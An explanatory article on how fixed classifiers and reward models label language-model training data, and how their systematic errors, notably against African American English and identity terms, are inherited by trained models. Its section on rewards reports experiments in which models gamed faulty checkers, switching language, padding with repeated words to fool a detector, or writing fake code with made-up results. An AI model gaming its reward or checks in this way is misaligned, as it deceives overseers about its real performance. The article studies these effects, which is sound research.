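# How a fixed classifier's judgments become part of a language model through training labels

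## What is a fixed classifier, and how do its judgments get into training?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers build one in two broad stages, pretraining and post-training. During pretraining, the model predicts the continuations of existing texts, mostly web pages, and after each batch the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuations a little more probable. A large run uses trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Post-training then teaches the model to answer questions and follow instructions. Part of that stage trains the model to imitate good answers. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, another system scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely.

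At both stages developers need to tell good text from bad, and they often use a classifier to do it. A classifier is a separate program, usually much smaller than the language model, that takes a piece of text and returns a score, such as a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the text is to be abusive. The developer picks a threshold, say 0.5, and counts text that scores above it as abusive. A classifier whose scores serve as training labels is a *labeller*. It is *fixed* if nobody updates it while the language model trains. Developers often download a finished classifier, or call someone else's over the internet, and take its scores as given.

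### Perspective API

One of the most widely used labellers began as a tool for newspaper comment sections. Jigsaw, a technology incubator inside Google's parent company Alphabet, launched Perspective API in February 2017 (an API is a service that other people's software can call). Nieman Lab (2017) reported that The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia were testing it at launch. Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, said that a team at the Times read an average of 11,000 comments a day before publication, and that the paper could open comments on only about a tenth of its articles. Jigsaw trained Perspective on hundreds of thousands of comments labelled by human reviewers. It gives a new comment a higher score the more the comment resembles those the reviewers called toxic.

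For this system, Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if it is impolite, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive other people out of the conversation. The definition concerns manners and their effect on other readers, so it doesn't cover politely worded instructions for poisoning a neighbour. Perspective also returns separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and a few other attributes, but most later research kept only the toxicity score.

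Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of readers would object to a comment, nor does it measure how bad the comment is. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a test set that was half toxic and half harmless, which no real collection of text resembles. Any threshold is therefore a convention, and researchers often did not report theirs. Jigsaw also retrained Perspective from time to time without publishing version numbers. It is still a fixed labeller for training purposes, because a corpus scored once keeps those scores even if Perspective later changes.

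Perspective was free, fast and available in 18 languages, and Jigsaw (2021) reported that it handled 500 million requests a day. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering and product at Jigsaw, said Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had used it to test their language models' output and to remove harmful text from training data.

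Hartmann and colleagues searched the research literature for papers that use or study Perspective and found 241. Eighteen are critiques. The other 223 consist of 83 that compare Perspective with other detectors, 50 that use it to study online discussion, 61 that use it to evaluate language models and 29 that use it to filter pretraining data. The filtering papers are a modest share, but one filtered corpus can be used to train many models, and the count leaves out any filtering that companies did without publishing.

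Perspective is still running in the first week of December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as its last day. Jigsaw says it is ending the service because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. It stopped taking requests for new access in February and offers no help with migration.

### Four routes from a score to a model

The simplest use of a score is to filter text. A developer scores every document, discards those on the wrong side of the threshold, and trains on the rest. Google and DeepMind have both reported doing this with Perspective. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open model from Switzerland, describes a recent example with other classifiers. The model's developers trained a toxicity classifier for each of nine languages, scored the web documents in those languages, and removed the 5% with the highest scores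 in each. Because the cut-off is a percentile, the share removed is the same however toxic a language's documents are overall.

Other projects use an absolute score as the cutoff. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which describes a small Hindi model, set aside every document with a toxicity score of 4 or more. That came to 498,892 documents out of 83.6 million, or 0.6%. The classifiers and languages differ, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but the amount of text removed clearly depends on the chosen cutoff as well as on the text.

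A developer can also use two thresholds. *CuratorKIT* (2026) presents a toolkit for preparing post-training data, which uses the open-source toxicity classifier Detoxify. Detoxify scores each sample for six kinds of toxicity, and the toolkit uses the highest score. In the example configuration, the toolkit keeps samples that score below 0.1 and removes those that score above 0.5. For samples in between, the user can have a language model give a second opinion. The documentation recommends raising the lower threshold to 0.2 for clinical, legal or social science text, which often discusses unpleasant subjects without being toxic.

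Tagging, also known as conditional training, keeps the bad text in the training data and marks it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) split their training documents into sentences and scored each one with Detoxify. They put a "good" marker in front of every sentence that met the threshold and a "bad" marker in front of the others, and the model learned to predict the text together with its markers. To generate text, they prompted the trained model with the "good" marker. With this method, the model still learns vocabulary and facts from the bad sentences while learning to distinguish them from the good ones. Korbak and colleagues note that Google's PaLM 2 (2023), an early industrial use of the method, got good results on toxicity with markers on only a fraction of its pretraining data.

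The third route gives some text more weight than other text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes one way to do this. The developers first trained a quality filter, a classifier that rates how good a web page is as training material. Its positive examples were chatbot conversations, instruction data and answers from a question-and-answer collection, and its negative examples were ordinary web pages. "Quality" here means, in effect, resemblance to the positive examples. The developers then sorted their web pages into 24 topics, divided each topic into 20 bands by quality score, and used a curve to set how many times each band appears in the training data. In the report's example curve, the bottom 40% of pages do not appear and the top 5% appear seven times.

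Reward-weighted regression is a smoother version of the same idea. Ordinary pretraining trains the model to increase $\log \pi_\theta(x)$, the log-probability it gives to a text $x$, with equal weight on every text. Reward-weighted regression multiplies this term by $\exp(R(x)/\beta)$, where $R(x)$ is the text's score, with higher meaning better, and the constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the score counts. Dropping is the crude case in which the multiplier is either 1 or 0. Korbak and colleagues tried reward-weighted regression on toxicity and got only slight improvements.

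The last route, rewarding, is used in post-training. The labeller scores answers that the model has just written, and reinforcement learning pushes the model (the *policy*) towards answers that score well. The labeller can be a reward model, trained to score the quality of answers, or a general language model instructed to act as a judge. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares the two by training the same small model once with Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model that returns only a number, and once with a larger language model as the judge.

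The answers a judge rewards depend a good deal on its instructions. Under the prompt in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the judge must give a whole-number score from 0 to 9. Exact compliance with the user's request comes first, ahead of helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. The judge must also give very low marks to any answer crafted to win a high score, which suggests that the researchers expected such answers.

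### Why use a ready-made classifier at all?

Developers use classifiers to label training data mostly because there is too much of it for people to read. *Olmo 3* reports 9.7 billion web documents left after duplicates were removed. At the Times's old pace of 11,000 comments a day, one team of moderators would need about 2,400 years to read them, and probably more, since a web page is usually longer than a comment. Korbak and colleagues say that labelling with a classifier takes little compute compared with pretraining, since the classifier can be much smaller than the model being trained.

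Post-training has a different bottleneck because a program can check only some kinds of answers. It can check the answer to a sum against a reference, but no reference exists for a letter of condolence or a plan for a garden. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares models trained with such checking programs and models trained with a reward model. The two did about equally well on questions with checkable answers, but the models trained with a reward model did much better on open-ended ones. Another language model graded the open-ended answers, so this result relies on one automatic judge to evaluate models trained with another, though the advantage remained with a different judge.

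Filters and tags also reduce toxicity, at least by the usual measure. In experiments by Korbak and colleagues, text from an ordinarily pretrained model had an average toxicity score of 0.0141. Conditional training lowered it to 0.0011, roughly a thirteenth, and simply dropping flagged text was also among the better methods. The models were tiny by present standards, at 124 million parameters. Detoxify also supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so the results cannot reveal its own mistakes. Even Jigsaw's Vasserman advised restraint, telling Tech Brew that it is easy to remove too much, since abuse often mentions the groups it targets and a heavy filter can leave a model unable to talk about them.

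### Who labels training data in 2025 and 2026

*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a French-English model family, describes quality filters as becoming a standard step and notes that the first two generations of OLMo, Olmo 3's predecessors, used two different ones. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025), a report on an Indian model, describes using a mix of ready-made and custom classifiers to sort documents into low, medium and high quality, then keeping only the high group.

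The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, a popular web dataset, scores pages for educational value, and it helped choose English text in all five stages of pretraining for the 70-billion-parameter model in *Apertus*. The developers used two versions of FineWeb-Edu, a loose one that keeps about a third of the underlying web data and a strict one that keeps about a tenth. Later in training they switched to DCLM-Edu, which was made by running the same classifier on a different web collection. They also exempted both datasets from their toxicity filter, reasoning that selection for educational content had already filtered them. In the first and fourth stages, these datasets were the only general English web text in the mix, so the educational score took the place of the toxicity filter for all of that text.

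*Olmo 3* seems to describe a similar approach. Its main account of how the developers cleaned their web data mentions a blocklist of adult and spam sites, a language detector, a topic classifier and the quality filter, but no toxicity scorer.

General language models now do part of this work. The Olmo 3 developers prompted two sizes of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to find private information in academic PDFs, and removed 4.9% of the collection as a result. More often, a large model labels a sample of documents, and developers train a smaller classifier to reproduce its labels. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) prompted a language model to score documents as educational, scientific or toxic, and trained its filters on the scores. The final corpus then depends on the judgments of a language model that was never run on most of it.

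Commercial developers disclose less. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the company uses its Moderation API and other safety classifiers to keep harmful and sensitive material out of training. The GPT-5.6 card, published in 2026, mentions safety classifiers without naming any.

Several tools could replace Perspective for labelling toxicity. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma mark text as safe or unsafe against a written list of harms that the user supplies. Hartmann and colleagues consider that an improvement but note that it leaves the definition of harm to whoever writes the list. Detoxify, by their account the most used open alternative, is much more closely related to Perspective. Its makers trained it on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw organised. According to Jigsaw, one of these drew on about 2 million labelled comments from Civil Comments, a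 platform that closed in 2017. The version of Detoxify that Korbak and colleagues used in 2023 is the default in *CuratorKIT* in 2026. After Perspective's servers shut down at the end of December, anyone who has downloaded Detoxify can still label text with a classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments.

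## How does a labelling error become part of a model?

Training fits a model to its labels, whether they are right or wrong. Wrong labels have a lasting effect mainly when they have something in common. Suppose a toxicity classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless sentences. If those sentences have nothing in common, a model trained on the labels has no pattern to learn from the mistakes, but if most of them mention a religion, the model learns to treat mentions of religion as a sign of toxicity.

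### Random and systematic errors

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, calls an error random if its probability depends only on the true answer. It calls an error systematic if its probability also depends on another property of the text, such as its format or a keyword.

A short calculation shows why the distinction matters. Take a group of texts that a model can't tell apart, and let $q$ be the share of them that the labeller marks "bad". If the model gives "bad" a probability of $p$, its average loss (the penalty that training reduces) is

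$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p).$$

The loss is lowest where its slope, $-q/p+(1-q)/(1-p)$, is zero, which is at $p=q$. The best fit is therefore the labeller's rate, $P(\text{label}\mid\text{text})$, whether or not the labels are correct. *Trained Model in Supervised Deep Learning is a Conditional Risk Minimizer* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2022) proves the same result for any number of classes, assuming a model flexible enough to represent any function.

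Random errors change $q$ but not which label is in the majority. If the true chance that a text is bad is $\eta$ and the labeller flips each label with probability $\tau$, then $q=\tau+(1-2\tau)\eta$. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) shows that $q$ stays on the same side of 50% as $\eta$ for any $\tau$ below 50%. With 20% of labels flipped, the model gives clearly harmless text a 20% chance of being bad and clearly toxic text an 80% chance, so a cut-off at 50% still sorts every such text correctly.

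With more classes, the errors spread over more wrong answers and the limit is higher. According to *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022), errors spread evenly among 1,000 classes only start to hurt when more than 99.9% of labels are wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained a model to read handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one, and it still got over 90% right. If the random labels fall evenly on ten digits, about ten in every hundred are right by chance, so the right digit gets about 11 labels for every 10 that each wrong digit gets. That lead is enough if there is enough data, and Rolnick and colleagues needed considerably more. When the only labels are "good" and "bad", the margin is smallest because all the errors fall on one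 wrong answer.

A fixed classifier's errors are mostly systematic, because it gives the same text the same label every time and usually gives similar texts similar labels. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) makes this point about research on noisy rewards. One of the more reassuring experiments in that research drew new random flips on each pass through the data, so an error on one pass could cancel an error on the next. But a real checker that wrongly accepts a program will accept it again on the next pass.

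Xie and colleagues compared three patterns of labelling error on handwritten digits, keeping the share of wrong labels the same for each. They spread the errors evenly over the other digits, moved each wrong label to the next digit up, or took the labels from another classifier's predictions. Evenly spread errors had little effect on accuracy. With the next-digit errors, accuracy collapsed once about half the labels were wrong. The effect of the other classifier's errors fell between these two. In all three cases, the trained model's probabilities closely followed the label rates, as the proof predicts.

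All three models still did well with 30% of labels wrong, but they only had to pick the most likely digit, and a minority of wrong labels rarely changes which digit that is. A developer filtering a corpus acts on each label individually, so even a small minority of errors changes the text the language model is trained on.

### What dropping and tagging do to a corpus

Let $p(x)$ be the share of text $x$ in a corpus, and let $P(\text{good}\mid x)$ be the chance that the labeller passes it. By Bayes' rule, the share of $x$ among the passed texts is

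$$p(x\mid\text{good})=\frac{p(x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x)}{P(\text{good})}.$$

The denominator is the pass rate for the whole corpus, so text becomes more common if its own pass rate is above that average and rarer if it is below.

If the developer drops everything marked "bad", this formula describes the text that remains, and pretraining fits the model to that text. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) gives the version for a strict yes-or-no rule. Forbidden text has a probability of zero, and the probabilities of all other text are scaled up by the same factor so that the total is still 1.

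Tagging leads to the same formula. A well-fitted model prompted with the "good" tag samples from $p(x\mid\text{good})$. Unlike a model trained on filtered text, it has also learned $p(x\mid\text{bad})$.

This example uses invented numbers to show the effect of a systematic labelling error. African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans use. Suppose AAE makes up 2% of a corpus, standard English makes up the rest, and 5% of the text in each variety is toxic. The labeller catches 80% of the toxic text in both varieties, but it also flags some harmless text as toxic, which is called over-flagging. It flags 3% of harmless standard English and 20% of harmless AAE.

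| | Standard English | AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the corpus | 98% | 2% |
| Toxic and flagged | 4% | 4% |
| Harmless but flagged | 2.85% | 19% |
| Passed as "good" | 93.15% | 77% |
| Share of all "good" text | 98.34% | 1.66% |
| Share of all "bad" text | 93.6% | 6.4% |

The middle three rows are percentages of each variety. AAE makes up 2% of the corpus and 77% of it passes, compared with 92.8% of all text, so its share of the "good" text is 0.02 × 0.77 / 0.928, or 1.66%. That is about a sixth less than its share of the corpus. AAE makes up 6.4% of the "bad" text, more than three times its share of the corpus, and 83% of that AAE is harmless.

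This happens because the errors fall unevenly on the two varieties, not because of how many there are. Overall, the labeller flags 3.34% of the corpus's harmless text. If it made the same number of mistakes but at the same rate in both varieties, AAE would be 2% of the "good" text and 2% of the "bad" text. The corpus would be a little smaller but otherwise unchanged.

The loss grows with the length of the passage if every sentence has to pass. Suppose the developer keeps only ten-sentence passages in which every sentence is tagged "good", and the labeller's decisions are independent. An AAE passage survives with probability $0.77^{10}$, or 7.3%, and a standard one with probability $0.9315^{10}$, or 49%. AAE then falls to 0.3% of the text.

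Independence is a strong assumption. If the labeller accepted every sentence in some documents and rejected every sentence in others, at the same overall rates, the figure would go back to 1.66%. Developers can also avoid the ten-sentence rule by averaging the sentence scores over each document and comparing the average with a threshold, as Korbak and colleagues did. Averaging cancels random errors in single sentences, but if the labeller scores every AAE sentence a little too high, the document's average is too high by the same amount.

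The effect is also weaker when a prompt has already set the dialect. Each "good" tag multiplies the odds of AAE against standard English by $0.77/0.9315$, or about 0.83. If a user's message makes it 99% likely that the next sentence is in AAE, one tag lowers this to 98.8%, and ten tags lower it to about 94%. A model like this would rarely write AAE unprompted but could still continue a text in AAE, so testing only one of these situations would be misleading.

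### What weighting and rewarding do

Weighting replaces the pass rate with a multiplier. Under reward-weighted regression, a model that fits the weighted data perfectly gives text $x$ a probability proportional to $p(x)\exp(R(x)/\beta)$, where $R(x)$ is the labeller's score. Repeating the best pages also multiplies their weight, by the number of times each page appears.

Reinforcement learning starts from a model $\pi_0$ instead of a corpus. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the labeller gives a reward $r(x,y)$. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the policy $\pi$ maximises

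$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Korbak's thesis explains that without the penalty, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring answer, or a few answers if they tie.

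To find the best policy with the penalty, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r$ and putting the result into the objective turns it into $\lambda\log Z(x)-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The policy can't change the first term, and the second is at its highest, zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the best policy is $\pi^*$. It has the same form as the weighted corpus, with $\pi_0$ in place of $p$ and $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$.

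In a second invented example, the starting model is equally likely to give two equally good answers, and the labeller scores one of them 0.5 lower because of its dialect. With $\lambda=0.5$, the other answer becomes $e^{0.5/0.5}\approx2.7$ times as likely, and the disfavoured answer's probability falls from 50% to 27%. With $\lambda=0.1$, the ratio is $e^{5}\approx148$, and the probability falls to 0.7%. The labeller's error is the same size in both cases, but its effect depends on $\lambda$, which the developer probably chose for other reasons. This makes it hard to say in advance how large an error in a reward model is acceptable.

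A labelling error changes the policy only if it changes the score differences between answers to the same prompt. If the labeller lowers the score of every possible answer to a prompt by half a point, $Z(x)$ cancels the change and the policy stays the same. A bias against AAE therefore does the most damage on prompts the policy might answer in either AAE or standard English, and does none if it lowers the score of every answer the policy might give by the same amount.

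Random errors in rewards mostly weaken the signal. Suppose good answers should get 1 and bad ones 0. If the labeller wrongly rewards a random 10% of bad answers and wrongly rejects a random 20% of good ones, the gap between their average rewards shrinks from 1 to 0.7. The policy still moves in the right direction, but less strongly. Gupta and Joshi report one result in which a model trained on mathematics problems with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions scored 72.0% on a test, against 75.9% with clean rewards. But this tolerance varies between models, and another model collapsed with 30% flipped.

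*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where every answer could be checked. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. When the checker was set to reject every correct answer written in English, almost no correct answer earned a reward at first. Then a model from the Qwen family learned to answer in Chinese. The other model, OLMo 3, learned to insert repetitive English words, which fooled the language detector. Both then got better at arithmetic.

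Egashira and colleagues class this result as a delay because accuracy recovered. It looks much worse as a case of a model inheriting an error from its labels. The Qwen model stopped using English because of a labelling error, and an arithmetic test would not have shown it. A labeller that marks down a dialect applies a milder form of the same pressure, and the policy can drop the dialect while still giving correct and helpful answers.

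### How blind spots work the other way

A blind spot is a kind of harmful text that the labeller regularly tags as good. In the invented corpus, the labeller misses a fifth of the toxic text, or 1% of the corpus. Suppose the missed text is all politely worded incitement, and the labeller catches all open abuse. All the polite incitement is then tagged "good", and its share rises from 1% of the corpus to 1.08% of the "good" text, which contains no open abuse.

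A developer who prompts the model with the "good" tag gets slightly more incitement than an untagged model would produce. If the developer then measures toxicity with the same labeller, the score won't reflect the extra incitement. The labeller always passes ten polite incitements in a row, but it passes ten harmless AAE sentences in a row only 11% of the time, again assuming independence.

Filtering and tagging can amplify a blind spot by a factor of at most $1/P(\text{good})$, about 1.08 here, even when the affected text always passes. Rewards have no such limit. If a harmful kind of answer starts as 1% of answers and the labeller scores it 0.5 higher than the alternatives, its share rises to 60% with $\lambda=0.1$.

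Egashira and colleagues deliberately built errors into their arithmetic checker. In one test, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write what looked like Python code followed by a made-up result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the accepted word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The models usually put "Certainly" in front of ordinary, correct reasoning, so rewarding the word did less damage. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends mainly on how often the model already produces the rewarded pattern and whether that pattern tends to occur with right or wrong answers.

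The checker's initial error rate was a poor guide to how well the trained models would do. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, whether above or below it. The researchers then halved this range by accepting near misses on only one side. The checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the trained models did worse, apparently because the rewards pushed all their answers in one direction.

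### When does a model not copy its labeller's errors?

Inheritance means that a trained model shows its labeller's systematic errors more than it would have without those labels. Inheritance is often incomplete. The best-known evidence comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested whether a large model trained on a small model's labels can outperform the small model. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those. They also trained the large model separately on correct labels to set a ceiling. They then measured how much of the gap between the small model and that ceiling the large model closed when it learned from the small model's labels.

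The larger model nearly always closed some of the gap, and on 22 language tasks the largest models often closed more than half. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model already represents concepts such as "this sentence follows from that one" well, and that even faulty labels can be enough to get the model to use them. When the two models differed most in size, adding a training term that rewarded confident predictions, even ones that contradicted the labels, raised the share of the gap closed from about 25% to nearly 80%. In reward modelling, the task that matters most here, a larger model learned from a smaller one which chatbot answers people prefer, and it usually closed only about 10% of the gap.

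The larger models must also have copied some of the small model's errors, since they agreed with it more often than it was right. When the gap in size was large, their accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. They seem to have learned the intended task first and the small model's errors afterwards.

Burns and colleagues also tested whether the pattern of errors matters, apart from their number. When the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly, it gained little over the supervisor. It did much better when the same number of errors was placed at random. In another test, the researchers mislabelled the longest texts, and the students learned these errors much faster than they learned a weak model's natural mistakes. When the prompt included the weak model's label, the students closed 0.2% of the gap instead of the usual 20%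 or so. Dialect is probably also an easy pattern to learn, because a language model has to recognise it to predict the next word well.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) states this idea mathematically for a simple class of students, linear models trained on squared error. In the basic case, it splits the labeller's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. The student inherits all of the first part, however small, and none of the second. In one example, the labellers have the same average squared error, 5, in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on where the labellers' largest errors lie.

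This result is a reason to doubt that more capable models are less likely to inherit labelling errors, since they can represent more patterns, including patterns of error. But Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes. The two findings may be compatible, because Li and Cai's theory doesn't cover the ordinary fine-tuning of a neural network, and Burns and colleagues trained on fairly little data for a short time. They say that a student simply fitted to unlimited labels from a weak supervisor should end up imitating it perfectly.

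Later work mostly supports limited training as part of the explanation. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and concludes that a strong model should avoid training too long on weak labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier theory: the student can represent more than its teacher, its training includes stronger safeguards against overfitting, or its training stops before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. The paper's own analysis adds the number of teacher-labelled examples as a factor.

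A student may also be more accurate than its labeller on average but no more accurate on a minority of cases. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied image models that learn shortcuts, such as identifying a bird's species by whether the background is land or water. The minority consists of the pictures where the shortcut fails. In their theory, a student with enough labelled examples always outperforms its labeller if the minority's share is the same in the labeller's training data and in the data it labels. The advantage shrinks with the square of the difference between the two shares and can disappear.

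Their experiments on four image collections agreed. When the teacher had learned from skewed data, giving the student a more balanced set of pictures reduced its advantage over the teacher, which surprised the researchers. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about helped in 67 of 70 comparisons. But with skewed teachers, those examples tended to include fewer from the minority. If the result carries over to text, a student would have less of an advantage over a labeller trained on newspaper comments, because AAE is unlikely to make up the same share of those comments as of a web corpus.

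All of these experiments test whether a student can label examples better than its teacher. That question applies to a reward model or a small filter that learns from a larger model's labels. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) relied on a student improving on its teacher's labels when it built a classifier to remove medical text from pretraining data. The paper described its training labels as "noisy in systematic ways", and the hope was that the classifier would learn the underlying distinction anyway. It also kept the trainable part of the classifier very simple, partly to make it less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

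Under tagging, the language model learns to predict which text carries which tag, so it would predict its training data less well if it associated the "good" tag with text that really is good rather than text the classifier labelled good. It also sees many examples from which to learn the patterns in the classifier's labels. The corpus that Korbak and colleagues tagged held 3.3 billion tokens, and large commercial pretraining runs are now thousands of times larger. Under filtering, the model never sees the labels, so it can't learn to disagree with them, and it can't learn from the text that the developer removed.

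## What do these classifiers get wrong, and for whom?

In the invented corpus, the labeller flagged 20% of harmless AAE and 3% of harmless standard English. Researchers have measured wider gaps. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on about 25,000 labelled tweets. Among tweets that annotators had not called offensive, it marked 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English more typical of white Americans. Perspective had the same tendency, giving "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday", which AAE speakers understand as harmless, a score of 0.95.

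### Where the bias against dialects and identity terms comes from

Some of the error is already in the human labels. In that tweet corpus, tweets that were more likely to be in AAE were also more likely to be labeled offensive (a correlation of 0.42). Sap and colleagues then asked new annotators whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. Annotators who saw only the text answered yes for 42.5% of the AAE tweets. The figure was 33.1% among annotators who also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and 30.1% among those asked to consider the author's likely race. The experiment doesn't show which answers were right, since about three quarters of the annotators were white and some may have answered more cautiously once the task mentioned race. But the results suggest that annotators judge AAE more harshly when they know nothing about the speaker, as is the case for most training labels.

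The 46.3% may therefore be too low, because it was calculated by treating the annotators' labels as correct. If annotators wrongly labeled an AAE tweet offensive and the classifier flagged it, the tweet counts as correctly classified. Overall accuracy is even more misleading. The classifier matched the labels on 94.3% of the AAE tweets and only 87.5% of the others, presumably because most AAE tweets in the test set were labeled offensive and the classifier often predicted that label for them.

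The choice of text for annotation also affects what a classifier gets wrong. The tweets in this corpus came from a search for 1,000 terms from a database of hate speech, and annotators called 77% of them offensive. A classifier trained on such a collection probably gets few examples of ordinary conversation in AAE.

Jigsaw's own researchers found a similar problem with identity terms. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Dixon, Li and colleagues showed that imbalances in the training data can cause it. If "gay" appears mostly in insults, a classifier can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. An early version of Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists three possible causes of such errors: who comments online, who labels the comments, and how researchers choose which comments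 to label.

Outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributes to Perspective's errors, because Jigsaw didn't document who its annotators were. Hartmann and colleagues found that Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to drive people away, but its instructions let annotators call a comment toxic for either reason alone. That makes it easier to label friendly swearing as toxic.

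Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data, and its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, an earlier model from the same developer, on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard English. The average score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English. This is weak evidence, because the two sets of tweets are about different things and nobody checked which ones were toxic. The same paper also compares two sentences that differ by one word, which is a cleaner test but only a single case. "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" scored 0.68, and the version with "Muslim" scored 0.90.

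### What filters remove from web corpora

These errors matter for pretraining if they change which documents a developer keeps. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used an automatic dialect detector to look for AAE in 12 open pretraining corpora. The detector marked 0.07% of the documents in C4, a widely used web corpus, as AAE. C4's creators had removed every page containing a word on a blocklist, and the share was 0.11% in a version without that step. By the document counts, the blocklist removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those marked as AAE.

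FineWeb-Edu had the lowest share, at 0.0009%. That is about a thirtieth of the share in a sample of FineWeb, the collection its developers filtered to make it. A filter for educational value should produce part of this drop, since everyday conversation seldom teaches school subjects, but the effect on a language model is the same whether or not the filter should have removed the text.

The dialect detector was often wrong. Three native speakers of AAE checked 1,054 texts from C4, most of which the detector had marked as AAE. They found features of AAE in 44.7% of the texts to which the detector gave a 50% to 60% probability of being AAE, but in only 23.0% of those to which it gave more than 90%. Many of the false hits were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The true shares may be less than half of those reported, unless the detector also missed a lot of AAE, which this check could not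 measure.

This weakens the paper's main result about filters. Deas and colleagues compared how 16 language, toxicity and quality filters scored web texts in AAE and in mainstream English, and 13 were more likely to keep the mainstream texts. They used texts to which the detector gave a probability of at least 80%. In C4, the native speakers had found AAE features in less than a third of such texts. If the same is true of the corpus they used, some of the filters may have been rejecting lists of keywords, which a quality filter should do.

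A second test used better samples of AAE: transcribed conversations, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the tweets or lyrics. But this test had no matching texts in mainstream English, so it can't measure bias against the dialect. The 13-of-16 result agrees with what Sap and colleagues found, but it's a poor guide to the size of the bias.

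Even the AAE that remains in a corpus may be a poor sample. The native speakers judged 51% of the texts with AAE features in the filtered C4 unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. They thought most of those were written by machines, and others by companies imitating AAE on social media. They also judged 28.9% of the AAE texts in the filtered corpus unsuitable for a language model to generate, although they agreed very little on that question.

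### Seven systems on the same sentences

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guard models, which read a whole sentence, avoid the mistakes of a word list. The test used sentences from a web crawl that mention gender or regional origin, and ran four pretraining filters and three guard models on them. The filters were a list of slurs, a list of sexual words, the toxicity classifier behind the Dolma corpus, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. The guard models were Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which comes from an academic safety benchmark.

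The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system flagged. It leaves out HateBERT, which flagged less than 1% in every row.

| Sentences mentioning | Sexual-word list | Slur list | Dolma classifier | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 5.7 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 3.5 | 20.5 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
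| Central America | 99.3 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |
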